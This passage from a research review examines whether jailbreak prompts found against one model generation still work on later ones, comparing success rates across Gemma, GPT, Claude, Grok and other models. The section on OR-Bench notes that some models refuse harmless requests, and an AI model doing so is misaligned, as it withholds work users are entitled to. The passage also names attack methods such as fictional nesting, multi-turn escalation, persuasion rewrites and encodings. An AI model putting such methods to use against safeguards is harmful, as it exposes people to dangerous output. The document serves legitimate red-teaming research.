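In the misinformation category too, Gemma 4 was still vulnerable, but mostly not to the prompts that had worked on Gemma 3. New searches in this category had success rates of 79.6% on Gemma 3 and 52.8% on Gemma 4. A full archive has 36 misinformation prompts. Even if all of the roughly 6 Gemma 3 prompts that worked on Gemma 4 were in this category, only about 17% of the archive's misinformation prompts would have transferred, about a third of the success rate of a new search on Gemma 4.

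Mitra also compared which grid cells succeeded when the three other archives were replayed on Gemma 3. For any two archives, only 20% to 35% of the cells that succeeded with at least one succeeded with both. No large set of cells succeeded regardless of which archive the prompts came from.

Only 12.3% of the Gemma 4 archive had worked on Gemma 4 itself, though, which limited how much could transfer back to Gemma 3. The retention ratio, which divides the 4.5% to 6.7% success rate on Gemma 3 by that 12.3%, is 37% to 54%. These higher figures don't show strong backward transfer, because Gemma 3 answers some harmful requests with no jailbreak at all. This background rate inflates the ratio most when the success rate on the source model is low.

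Prompts from every source did worst on Gemma 4, so greater resistance in the newest model probably also explains part of the result. Mitra treats this ordering as tentative because the differences between pairs of models are small compared with the variation between seeds.

### Replay against plain requests

Mitra also sent the 400 HarmBench requests to each model without any jailbreak.

| Target model | Plain requests | Replayed prompts |
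|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 5.2% | 4.7–7.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 11.3% | 4.5–6.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 4.6% | 1.4–2.8% |

The replayed prompts did about as well as plain requests on Gemma 1 and worse on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, so replay may have added nothing. Chu and colleagues similarly found that PAIR's replayed prompts did no better on average than plain questions.

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because they cover different requests. The plain test used each of the 400 requests once. A full archive gives every harm category 36 cells, whatever its share of HarmBench, and the search filled those cells with the requests that scored best on the source model. The same request can also appear in several cells. The plain test was a single run per model, while the replay rates are averages over three archives. A proper control would send the plain version of each archived request to the same target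 and compare the answers one by one.

Encoding may also make the replayed prompts less effective. In a full archive, five out of six prompts disguise their text in some way, and some models may be unable to read them, as with the ciphers in Angell's study.

A separate benchmark, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern on Gemma 4. It tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, both plain and disguised by 11 known attacks. Across all eight models, unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7% under attack, but on Gemma 4 31B the attacks produced fewer unsafe answers than the plain requests did. The researchers had chosen the attack settings for their success on three other models, including Gemma 2 9B, so the test somewhat resembles replaying attacks from an older Gemma on a newer one.

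Maple and colleagues offer several explanations but can't decide between them. The model may recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse, it may fail to understand the disguised prompt, or the judge may fail to understand a disguised answer. The judge was also unreliable. On human-labelled answers, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. It must have flagged a much smaller share of safe answers in the benchmark, where it flagged only 18.7% of all answers, but such errors could still produce a small difference between two rates.

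### The June version and its correction

*Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs*, the first version of the Gemma study, appeared in June 2026. It used the same search and models but counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. The November version keeps those figures as the "non-refusal rate" but counts an attack as successful only if the answer is also harmful.

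| Test | June: any non-refusal | November: harmful non-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| New search on Gemma 1 | 59.4% | 21.3% |
| New search on Gemma 2 | 45.5% | 19.0% |
| New search on Gemma 3 | 68.7% | 33.7% |
| New search on Gemma 4 | 33.9% | 12.3% |
| Replay on Gemma 1 | 49–52% | 4.7–7.9% |
| Replay on Gemma 3 | 44–46% | 4.5–6.7% |
| Replay on Gemma 4 | 14–18% | 1.4–2.8% |

By Mitra's own estimate, the June count overstated harmful success by a factor of 2 to 3 for new searches and 6 to 16 for replay. The retention ratio from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 was inflated less because its numerator and denominator were both too high. The June ratio was 20% (14.0 / 68.7), compared with 7% now.

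The change in the count weakened the main conclusion about transfer. In June, old prompts seemed to work about 45% of the time on Gemma 3 but only 14% to 18% on Gemma 4. The June version presented this as a sign that Gemma 4's safety gains generalised beyond the attacks evolved against earlier models. When only harmful answers are counted, replaying old prompts fails nearly everywhere, including on the models that are easiest to jailbreak with a new search. Mitra now calls the low rate on Gemma 4 weaker evidence of generalising safety than the first version suggested.

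The interpretation of backward transfer changed even more. After correction, newer prompts succeed on Gemma 1 about as often as plain requests do, because most of the answers originally counted as successes were harmless. The original rates of 49% to 52% had suggested that these prompts exposed weaknesses present since the family's first generation.

The June figures are still valid as a measure of refusal. Gemma 4 refused 82% to 86% of the replayed prompts, while Gemma 3 refused just over half. But Gemma 3 produced no harmful content for 85% to 90% of the replayed prompts it did not refuse. Most of Gemma 4's additional refusals therefore blocked prompts that had not drawn harmful content from Gemma 3.

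The looser count, which treats any non-refusal as a jailbreak, distorted the replay results much more than those of the new searches. The search selects for harmful answers on one model, and that effect is mostly lost on another, while a harmless reply is easy to get from almost any model. Encoded text probably adds to the gap, because the looser count records a jailbreak whenever a model misreads the prompt and answers harmlessly. Mitra did not test this explanation.

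The correction greatly reduced some results by category. Copyright fell from 100% in all four generations to between 15.7% and 34.3%, and cybercrime on Gemma 4 fell from 48.1% to 1.9%. Before the correction, agreement between archives about which cells worked on Gemma 3 was 66% to 75%, about twice the corrected figure or more. Much of that earlier agreement came from archives finding the same kinds of prompt that Gemma 3 would answer harmlessly, rather than the same weaknesses.

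Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates in original papers, which they attribute partly to differing definitions of a successful jailbreak. Mitra moved from the loosest definition to one close to the strictest, though the later definition still counts harmful answers that are off-topic. Requiring a complete answer, as JailMeter does, would probably lower the rates again.

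### The withdrawn significance claims

The June version also reported the fall in success from Gemma 1 to Gemma 2 (p = 0.032) and the rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 (p = 0.030) as statistically significant. Mitra has withdrawn both claims of significance.

With three seeds per model, the smallest p-value this two-sided test can produce is 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Comparing two models gives six results, and if the models did not differ, each of the 20 ways to assign three of those results to the first model would be equally likely. The clearest possible outcome, in which every result for one model exceeds every result for the other, accounts for two of the 20, one in each direction, so its p-value is 2/20. The lower p-values in June came from a programming error, in which a strict comparison of decimal numbers dropped some of the arrangements the test should have counted.

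The significance results in the first version already looked suspect. The drop from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 was 34.8 points, larger than the 23.2-point rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, and results varied less between seeds for Gemma 4 than for Gemma 2. Yet only the smaller change came out as significant.

Four seeds per model would have made a p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03, possible in a single comparison. Mitra recommends at least five.

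The correction did not change the ordering. Every search on Gemma 3 succeeded more often (32.9% to 35.2%) than any search on Gemma 2 (9.7% to 30.6%) or Gemma 4 (7.5% to 14.8%). Gemma 3 also had the highest non-refusal rate and was the most vulnerable to plain requests. The plain-request result is hard to reconcile with the claim in both versions that static benchmarks would miss the rise and fall entirely, because sending 400 fixed requests to each model is a static benchmark, and it showed the same peak at Gemma 3.

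### How far to trust the harm labels

The new count depends on a small judge model's harmfulness labels, and harmfulness is harder to judge than refusal. Mitra had a larger model from the same family, Llama-3.1-70B, re-judge 52 answers. The two judges agreed 96.2% of the time on whether an answer was a refusal. Of the 46 answers the smaller judge had labelled harmful, the larger one also labelled 34 (74%) harmful.

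| Category | Labelled harmful by the 8B judge | Confirmed by the 70B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 21 | 18 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 6 |
| Copyright | 10 | 5 |

Cohen's kappa for the harm labels, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.15. Kappa can be this low despite a 74% confirmation rate because the sample consisted of high-scoring answers, and two judges who call most answers harmful will often agree by chance. The published figures imply that the larger judge also found harm in about three of the six answers that the smaller one had considered harmless. The judges would then have agreed on 37 of the 52 answers, or 71%, compared with about 66% expected by chance.

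The audit is too small and selective to correct the transfer rates, but it can give a rough idea of how much judging errors affect them. If a quarter of the successes on Gemma 3 were false and all of those on Gemma 4 were real, the retention ratio would rise from 7% to about 10%, which is still low. Missed jailbreaks on Gemma 4 could raise it further, but a sample of top-scoring answers provides little evidence about those. No human labels were available to settle which judge was right, and the two judges, both Llama models, may make the same mistakes.

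### Generation, size and family

Each Gemma model in the study is larger than the one before, from 7 to 31 billion parameters, so the effect of a new generation can't be separated from the effect of size. The direction of the size effect is also unclear. Maple and colleagues report, as a preliminary finding, that jailbreaks weakened three small models by about 21 points on average, far more than most of the larger ones.

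The red-teaming project Failure First found that attacks succeeded more often against the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 than against the 4-billion one. Differences in model size could therefore account for some of the rise in attack success from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, and some of the fall from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4.

A fairer test could compare models of similar size, since each generation comes in several. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) compares two small Gemma 4 models with Gemma 3n models of corresponding size on speech tasks. Researchers could replay jailbreak prompts on the same pairs.

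Mitra suspects that Gemma 3 became easier to jailbreak because it was the first generation to accept images, which may have disturbed earlier safety training. Gemma 4 also accepts images and was the hardest to jailbreak, so accepting images can't be the whole explanation. Other possibilities are a different mix of training data, a change in the safety training, or greater capability, which would give the search more to exploit. Greater capability would not easily explain why Gemma 3 also complied with more of the plain requests.

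These findings cover one model family and one kind of search, and a different set of prompts gave very different results on the same two generations. Failure First's April 2026 blog post, *New Models, Same Vulnerabilities*, reports that a fixed collection of older jailbreaks succeeded 60% of the time on both Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. But the success rate of an attack that nests the request in layers of fiction fell from 91.7% on Gemma 3 to 33.3% on Gemma 4, and the rate for one that escalates over several turns fell from 50% to 10%.

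This evidence is weak. The extended test recorded 342 attempts across ten types of attack, the post gives no success rate for plain requests, and equal totals don't show that the same prompts worked on both models. The project had also announced "no safety improvement" in Gemma 4, then corrected that claim after further tests. Still, the older jailbreaks weren't found by searching against a single Gemma model, so they were less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one generation. The 7% retention ratio applies to prompts that MAP-Elites evolved against Gemma 3, and prompts with another origin may keep working considerably longer.

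## Does a failed old prompt show a patch or broader robustness?

Most of the prompts that Mitra found on Gemma 3 failed on Gemma 4, but Gemma 4's prompts also failed on Gemma 3, which was easier to jailbreak. A failed replay can therefore have causes other than a safer target. There are four main possibilities:

- The new model has learned to refuse that particular wording, or a new filter detects it. This is a patch.
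- The new model has become harder to jailbreak in general, whatever the wording.
- The prompt depended on peculiarities of the old model, so it would fail on most other models too. This is a matter of fit.
- The prompt worked on the old model by luck and would usually fail there as well.

When an old prompt fails on a newer model, only a patch or a general gain in robustness would reflect work by the vendor. The prompt could also fail by chance or because it fits the newer model poorly, even if that model were no safer.

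### Telling the explanations apart

Replaying the old prompt on the new model can't distinguish these causes, but four further tests can. The table shows the result each test should give if only one cause is at work.

| Cause of the failure | Fresh run on the new model | Old prompts on unrelated models | Old prompts again on the old model | Harmless questions in the same wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
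| Patch | Still succeeds | Many work | Most work | New model refuses many |
| General robustness | Rarely succeeds | Many work | Most work | New model answers |
| Fit to the old model | Still succeeds | Few work | Most work | New model answers |
| Luck | Still succeeds | Few work | Few work | New model answers |

Rerunning the attack from scratch on the new model tests for general robustness. If the same attacker, with the same number of queries and the same judge, succeeds about as often on the new model as on the old one, the new model is no harder to jailbreak with that attack, even if many old prompts fail. Changing the attacker spoils the comparison, because a stronger one may find more jailbreaks even on a safer model.

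Replaying the old prompts on other vendors' models shows how much the prompts depended on the model they were refined against. In PAIR's original transfer test, most of the prompts refined against GPT-4 failed on Gemini-Pro, although Google had presumably never seen them and a new PAIR run against Gemini-Pro jailbroke it for most requests. Most of those failures were probably due to luck and to the prompts being fitted to GPT-4. For a fair test, the comparison models should be about as easy to jailbreak as the old model. The prompts should also be unpublished, because several vendors may patch a well-known prompt at the same time.

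A search can succeed by luck because it makes many attempts. Suppose each prompt has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer. With 90 tries, the search will find a "successful" prompt for about 60% of requests (1 − 0.99⁹⁰), but only about 1% of those prompts will work a second time. Setting the temperature to 0 removes much of this randomness, but *Jailbreak Foundry* warns that commercial models may still behave inconsistently. Researchers can check for lucky successes by sending each prompt to the old model several more times before the vendor withdraws that model.

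Harmless questions exposed the safeguard in GPT-3.5, which refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question appeared inside a known jailbreak prompt. Such a refusal is strong evidence of a patch, as long as the old model answers the same prompt. If the new model answers, that is only weak evidence against a patch, because a vendor can train a model to refuse a jailbreak's wording only when the request inside it is harmful. The test also suits handwritten templates better than PAIR's prompts, which have no fixed template around the request, so researchers would have to rewrite each one around a harmless request while keeping its style.

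### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An attacker loop jailbreaks an old model for 50 of 100 requests. Researchers then send the 50 successful prompts to the new model, and 10 of them work, so the transfer rate is 20%. They also run the loop afresh on the new model. Here are two possible results:

| Invented results | Old model | New model, if still easy to jailbreak | New model, if much harder |
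|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh run | 50 of 100 requests | 45 of 100 requests | 8 of 100 requests |
| Old prompts that work | – | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

If the fresh run succeeds for 45 requests, the new model is about as easy to jailbreak as the old one, since a difference of 5 requests in 100 could easily be chance. Success fell by four fifths for the old prompts but by at most a tenth for the search, so the 40 failures must come mainly from a patch, fit or luck. The replay alone would have greatly overstated the gain in safety.

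If the fresh run succeeds for 8 requests, the search's success rate has fallen by 84%, about as much as the old prompts' rate. Greater resistance to this kind of search is enough to explain the failed replay, though the vendor may also have patched some wordings. The replay found jailbreaks for 10 requests, so the fresh run's 8% underestimates how many requests the new model can be made to answer.

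In the case with 45 successes, further tests could separate the causes of the 40 failures. Suppose the researchers send the 50 prompts to the old model again and 40 work. The retention ratio is then 10/40, or 25%, and luck accounts for about 10 of the failures. Suppose also that 32 prompts work on an unrelated model that is as easy to jailbreak as the old one. Fit would then account for about 8 more failures, leaving about 22 to attribute to a patch. If only 10 prompts had worked on the unrelated model, the same number as on the new model, the researchers would not need to assume a patch.

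This division is rough because it assumes that the prompts that work on the unrelated model are among the 40 that worked twice on the old one. Asking harmless questions in the old wording would provide a check. If the new model refused half of them and the old model refused almost none, a patch would be the obvious explanation.

### Fresh PAIR runs on recent models

No study has run all these tests on one pair of recent models, but *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) includes fresh PAIR runs on several successive models. It ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 models. One of the tests is PAIR, which aiXamine's documentation describes as a new attacker loop for each target. The score is the share of requests for which the target never gave an unsafe answer, so a score of 75 means PAIR succeeded for 25% of requests.

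Two other tests use fixed kinds of attack. The Jailbroken set applies attacks that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described in 2023, such as manipulative instructions and role-play. The Cipher set encodes harmful requests. The main results use model names such as "GPT-5" and "Claude-4.5", but an appendix shows that most were smaller or faster versions. The table uses the exact names.

| Model | Resistance to PAIR | Resistance to Jailbroken set | Resistance to Cipher set |
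|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 84.2% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 98.8% | 96.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 41% | 99.1% | 71.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 23% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 38% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 20% | 94.9% | 96.2% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models were much harder for PAIR to jailbreak than their predecessors. Its success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 25% on GPT-5 mini, and from 59% on Claude 3.5 Haiku to 4% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Patches against old PAIR prompts can't by themselves explain these drops, because PAIR generated new prompts for each model.

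The Grok models are closer to the worked example's first case. From Grok 3 mini to Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of the Jailbroken attacks fell from 31.6% to 0.9%, a relative drop of 97%, while PAIR's success rate fell from 100% to 62%. Gemini 3 Flash also resisted about 95% of both fixed sets, but PAIR jailbroke it for 80% of requests.

The fixed sets can't even rank the models reliably. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast all resisted at least 99% of the Jailbroken attacks, while their resistance to PAIR ranged from 38% to 96%. The results show that resistance to well-known attacks is a poor guide to resistance to a new search. But neither set consists of old PAIR prompts, so the results don't show how many of those prompts would still work on these models.

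### How far to trust the PAIR scores

Deniz and colleagues list 522 requests from AdvBench for the PAIR test, but the actual number was probably about 100. Of the 20 published PAIR scores, 19 are whole numbers, and a score of exactly 75% is impossible with 522 requests. Assuming 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval is about 66% to 82% for GPT-5 mini and 2% to 11% for GPT-4o. That gap is far too large to be chance, but the 15-point gap between Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 Fast could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points.

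Neither the paper nor the documentation names the attacker model or gives the maximum number of rounds, so these rates can't be compared with those of other PAIR studies. The OpenAI comparison is also between a full-size model, GPT-4o, and a small one, GPT-5 mini. The two Claude models are better matched, as both are Haiku versions. Deniz and colleagues last tested the commercial models in November and December 2025, and all four vendors have since released newer models.

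Judging errors may make some models look weaker than they are, because each round of a search is another chance for a false success. If the judge wrongly marked 2% of harmless answers as jailbreaks, 20 tries per request would produce a false success for about a third of requests. Such errors can't explain why PAIR succeeded so rarely on Claude Haiku 4.5, but they may explain some of its success on Grok and Gemini. With the fixed attacks, the judge scores fewer answers per request, so there are fewer chances for error.

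The vendors' ordinary content filters were also on during the tests, as they would be for users. A gain from one model to the next may therefore come from a better filter instead of a change in the model itself. Someone outside the company would find the product about as hard to jailbreak either way, but the source of the gain affects what we can conclude about the model's training.

A model can also score well by refusing too much. One of aiXamine's tests, OR-Bench, consists of harmless requests that look somewhat like harmful ones. GPT-4o answered 93% of them and GPT-5 mini 66%, so part of OpenAI's gain may reflect greater caution. Among Anthropic's models, the share rose from 20% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 81% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that answers far more harmless requests and far fewer harmful ones has become better at telling them apart. However, OR-Bench uses plain requests, so it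 doesn't test how models react to harmless questions written in PAIR's style.

The study also helps show whether Gemma 3's weakness was due to its size, which Mitra's work on Gemma left open. The average score on the three jailbreak tests was 67.0 for Gemma 2 27B, 48.0 for Gemma 3 27B and 73.6 for Gemma 4 31B. These models are close in size, yet Gemma 3 was again the easiest to jailbreak, so size alone can't explain the pattern.

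### Resistance to one search is not resistance to all

Even a fresh run that fails shows resistance only to that kind of attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* ran its 30 attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. TAP never succeeded, and a test with TAP alone would have suggested that the model was immune to jailbreaks. But another method succeeded for 94% of requests, and the average success rate across the 30 attacks was 29.5%.

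The team also grouped the attacks by how they search. Six of the 30, including PAIR and TAP, use the target's answers to revise their prompts. Five others generate many independent versions and keep the best.

| Target model | Attacks that use the target's answers | Attacks that try independent versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 26.8% | 50.9% |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5.1, the success rate of attacks that learn from the target's responses fell by more than half, while that of attacks that try independent versions of a prompt rose slightly. The newer model was therefore more robust to attacks that use feedback, but not to all attacks. The team suggests that feedback helps only if the target's refusals contain useful information. If GPT-5.1 refuses in much the same way whatever the prompt, the attacker has little to learn from, even when a better prompt exists.

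Each group contains only a few attacks, and the groups differ in more than their use of feedback. PAIR and TAP date from 2023, so OpenAI has had years to prepare for them, while some of the other methods are much newer. This age gap may explain part of the difference in results.

### When the newer model is easier to jailbreak

Newer models can also become less robust. In Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the red-team study of three Anthropic models mentioned earlier, attacks succeeded about three times as often on Fable 5.1 as on its predecessor, Fable 5, with the older Opus 4.8 in between. These rates combine TAP with the one-shot persuasion attack, in which the attacker model rewrites the request once, using a persuasive argument. Each method made one attempt at each of 7,826 harmful requests, with a whole TAP search counted as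 one attempt.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that drew any response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP, counting only attempts with a response | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts with a response | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The response rates explain much of the difference in TAP's results. Fable 5 returned nothing to 44% of the attempts, and an empty response can't be harmful. Among attempts that drew a response, TAP succeeded almost as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, though those attempts may not be equally difficult for each model. The last two rows help show how the models differ, but blocking a request is still a defence, so the overall rates better reflect what an attacker would achieve.

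Persuasion is different because Fable 5.1 was by far the weakest model even when it responded. A single rewritten message worked on it almost as often as a full TAP search.

Requiring four of five judges to agree is a strict rule. The judges were models from different companies, and they reviewed only answers that a scorer had already flagged. GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% of these answers, while Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed only 20.0%. Fable 5 was the most robust model at every threshold, from one vote to five. Fable 5.1 was less robust than Opus 4.8 when at least three judges had to agree, but slightly more robust when one or two votes were enough.

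The panel did not review jailbreaks that the first scorer had missed, so the true rates may be higher. Franco read a small sample of the confirmed jailbreaks but did not have people check them systematically.

A bigger problem is that the attacker changed between rounds. Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with one version of Qwen, then attacked Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer one. The model that guided the TAP search also changed. Some of Fable 5.1's apparent weakness could therefore come from a better attacker.

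Franco argues that a stronger attacker should help all methods about equally, but persuasion's success rose 18-fold and TAP's rose much less. This argument is doubtful because a better writer could easily help persuasion more. A persuasion attempt is a single message, so its success depends on how well the attacker writes it, whereas TAP can make up for poor drafts by trying more of them. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would settle the question, which Franco did not do. He considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size.

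The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 doesn't have this problem, because both faced the same attacker. Franco also tested them with fixed disguises, such as encodings and a well-known role-play template. These succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Persuasion, like the fixed disguises, gets a single try without feedback, but it succeeded 18 times as often on Opus 4.8 and about 12 times as often on Fable 5. Both models therefore blocked nearly all the familiar disguises while remaining vulnerable to newly written prompts.

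### Gains in particular domains

One model may be much harder to jailbreak than another on some topics but no harder on others. Franco stopped the PAIR tests for technical and cost reasons, but only after they had covered several topics on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. PAIR succeeded in 18.5% of cybersecurity attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.3% on Fable 5. For ethical and social harms such as hate speech, its success rate was 6.4% on Opus 4.8 and 9.2% on Fable 5. Replaying old cybersecurity prompts would therefore probably make Fable 5 look much safer, while replaying old hate speech prompts might show no improvement.

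The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 was also uneven. TAP's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5% for child safety but rose from 2.9% to 11.3% for economic and other crimes. A stronger attacker can't explain the drop in child safety, so the newer model probably became safer in that area.

Evidence from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, suggests that such differences follow from where companies focus their effort. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that the institute's experts took about 5 hours to find universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in one model, but about 10 minutes for other harmful topics. Universal jailbreaks are methods that reliably draw out harmful and accurate information over many exchanges. Davies attributes the gap to dedicated work on a narrow set of biological requests, such as extra training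 or separate classifiers that flag harmful exchanges.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The older model took about 10 minutes and the newer one more than 7 hours. The report says that such gains apply to certain kinds of request.

A patch against one public attack could account for part of the 40-fold difference. The experts jailbroke the older model in 10 minutes with a public attack they already knew, and that time doesn't include the work of inventing it. The newer model took them more than 7 hours, probably because known attacks no longer worked. The ratio therefore roughly compares reusing a known attack with finding a new one. Still, 7 hours of expert work shows that the newer model was not easy to jailbreak.

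General improvements in capability seem to have contributed less. In data from a public jailbreaking competition, models with higher scores on a difficult science test were slightly more robust, but the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Greater capability alone is therefore little reason to expect a model's successor to resist old prompts. By the end of 2025, the institute's experts had still found a jailbreak for every model they tested.

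### Could enough patches add up to general robustness?

The distinction between a patch and general robustness may seem artificial, because if a vendor keeps patching new wordings, attackers might eventually run out of ones that work. Safety training also tends to affect more than its training examples. In the Qwen2 experiment by Liu and colleagues, general safety training was enough to make the model refuse most PAIR and TAP prompts.

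A simple calculation shows when patches would be enough. Suppose 10% of the prompts an attacker can write for a request work on the old model. Suppose also that the vendor then blocks a random share of all possible prompts, and the attacker gets 90 tries.

| Share of prompts blocked | Old prompts that still work | Requests jailbroken by a fresh run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 60% |
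| 99% | 1% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% |

Blocking 90% of prompts stops nine in ten old prompts, but a new search still succeeds for most requests. The search fails for most requests only once the vendor has blocked about 93% of prompts, and for nine in ten requests only at around 99%. Enough patches can therefore add up to robustness, but replay success falls sharply long before then. Real attackers would probably do better than this, since they can move away from blocked wordings instead of choosing at random.

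The results for Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash fit the middle of this progression, since both models mostly block familiar attacks but PAIR still succeeds against them. Claude Haiku 4.5 may be near the end of it, at least for PAIR. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic achieved this through many specific patches, broader training or better filters.

Deniz and colleagues doubt that current methods add up in this way. In the jailbreak tests, a model's scores for the attacks it resisted best and worst differed by 47 points on average. The researchers compare this gap to overfitting, in which training improves performance on familiar examples but not on new ones. The gap is consistent with overfitting, but they didn't examine what the models had trained on, and some attacks may be harder to resist.

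A vendor could test directly whether its safety training produces broader robustness by leaving some families of attack out of the training and running them on the finished model. If resistance to those attacks also rose, the training would have taught the model more than to refuse particular wordings. Outside researchers can't run this test on a commercial model because they don't know which attacks the vendor used in training. As the closest substitute, they can take an attack published after the model's release and run it on both that model and its predecessor.
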